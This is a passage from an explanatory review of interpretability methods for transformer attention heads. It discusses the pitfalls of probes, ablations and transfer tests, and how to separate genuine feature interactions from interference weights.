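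Jermyn and colleagues tried to avoid tables of cross terms. They trained matched pairs of query and key features to reproduce the attention patterns of real heads, allowing each query feature to interact only with its own partner. When each feature in a pair was a single direction, they struggled to closely match the original patterns without activating many pairs at once. About 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the match, however many features they added. They suspected that such simple pairs can't describe attention well, though poor training could also be responsible.

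### What can probes and ablations miss?

A probe is a simple model that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations. It can succeed even if the attention head it is applied to doesn't use the property. For example, a probe might perfectly predict the language of a text from a head's keys. But if every token in the context is in French, the language feature adds the same amount to every score for a given query, which doesn't change the attention weights after softmax.

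A linear probe can also fail to read a feature that the head uses. This can happen in Shi and colleagues' example of two features in opposite directions, where a linear readout explains only half of the variance. A head can still find the token with the first feature by selecting the highest score. A token with only that feature scores 1, an empty token scores 0, and a token with only the second feature scores −1. The head fails only if the target token has both features, which is rare. Low accuracy from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent or useless.

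Overlap also complicates ablation, which removes part of a model's activity to see what changes. Suppose a researcher removes C's direction from all the keys in the example with A, B and C. A's key changes from $(2, 0)$ to $(1, -1)$, and its score with A's query falls from 4 to 2. B's score falls by the same amount. This happens even in texts where C never occurs, so the experiment could make C seem important for matching A and B.

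The same ablation in the residual stream would leave A and B unchanged, because the three features are perpendicular there. Overlaps are generally smaller in the stream, so intervening before the head's projections is usually safer. Like Liu and Deng, researchers can also subtract only the estimated amount of a feature instead of removing its whole direction. This doesn't affect texts that lack the feature, provided that interference from other features doesn't cause the dictionary to register C when it is absent.

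### Does a head's apparent role carry over to other texts?

Researchers often conclude that a head performs a task because removing it hurts performance on the task, a probe can read the relevant information from it, and restoring its activity restores performance. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) added a fourth test, which moves the head's activity into a prompt for a different computation. For example, if the head carries an instruction to add, moving its activity into a subtraction prompt should push the model towards the sum.

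Quirke tested heads in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 nats on clock-time arithmetic, compared with at most 0.486 nats on other types of question. Restoring the activity of the leading head while the model processed the prompt reversed 82 percent of the drop on clock-time arithmetic.

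Moving that head's activity from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209 nats. In a control where both prompts asked for the same computation, the same procedure raised the log-probability of the source prompt's answer by 1.338 nats. The head was therefore carrying general content from the prompt, not a specific instruction to add. This makes sense for a head in the model's first layer, which has access to little more than the identities of the tokens. Without the control, the first result would have looked like a successful transfer.

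The paper gives eight examples of heads or groups of heads that passed the first three tests but failed the fourth. The effect was close to zero, went in the wrong direction or was no larger than in the controls. Quirke ran the full set of controls for about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, so the result isn't exhaustive.

Overlapping features could contribute to these failures, because moving a head's whole output moves everything in it. But Quirke didn't measure overlap, and a head with several perpendicular features would cause the same problem. The word "minus" is also still in the prompt, so the rest of the model may use it regardless of what the head contains. In one control, a task direction known to work raised Qwen's success rate from 27 to 80 percent when the prompt left the task unclear, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly specified a different task. The test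 therefore shows that the usual evidence doesn't establish a portable role for these heads, but it doesn't rule one out.

A single head may also be the wrong unit to interpret. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* studies transformers that have to track several independent processes and that represent each one in a subspace perpendicular to the others. Even though these subspaces didn't overlap, some heads contributed to more than one process, and some processes needed several heads. Combining the attention patterns with what each head copied revealed a clear computation, even when individual heads looked uninterpretable.

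### How can researchers tell use from interference?

An intervention can show that a connection affects the model, but this doesn't rule out interference, which also has real effects. The evidence is stronger if the connection improves predictions on ordinary text and removing it does more harm than removing a comparable connection. A failed intervention is also hard to interpret, because other heads may compensate. Kamath and colleagues suspect that this is why they had to change so many heads at once. When they held the attention patterns of all other heads fixed, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

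Measuring the effect of every connection on the loss is impractical in a large model, because a dictionary of 10 million features has 100 trillion possible pairs for each head. Olah and colleagues used their toy network to test estimates that take less computation, such as how often a connection is active and how large its average effect is. The estimates looked much more promising when the researchers measured how much of the benefit to the loss the estimates retained, rather than how many useful connections they found. But any average over ordinary text can miss a connection that is rarely active but important when it is.

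Testing connections one at a time also ignores how they work together. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) ranks all the connections in a toy network of this kind, keeps only the highest-ranked ones and measures the reduced network's loss. With a learned ranking, this loss was lower than the original network's. At least in this toy network, some interference weights were raising the loss, and the method could remove them without being given the intended connections.

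Whether researchers should discard interference weights depends on their goal. Olah and colleagues think these weights probably matter much less than the real ones for judging whether a model is aligned, though they aren't fully convinced. They also mention the hypothesis that interference helps cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. A researcher looking for such weaknesses would want to keep the interference weights.

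Another useful check is to train the same network again from a different random starting point. When Olah and colleagues did this with a toy network, the intended weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. The check works only if the two networks arrange their features differently. In some settings, both learned the same arrangement, so they had the same interference.

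Training a second dictionary on the same model takes fewer resources, but it tests for dictionary errors rather than interference. An interaction that disappears with the new dictionary probably came from errors in the old one, but one that remains could still be interference, because the overlap is in the model's weights. Agreement on general quality scores is even weaker evidence. Shi and colleagues cite work in which sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, so a comparison should also include a random dictionary.
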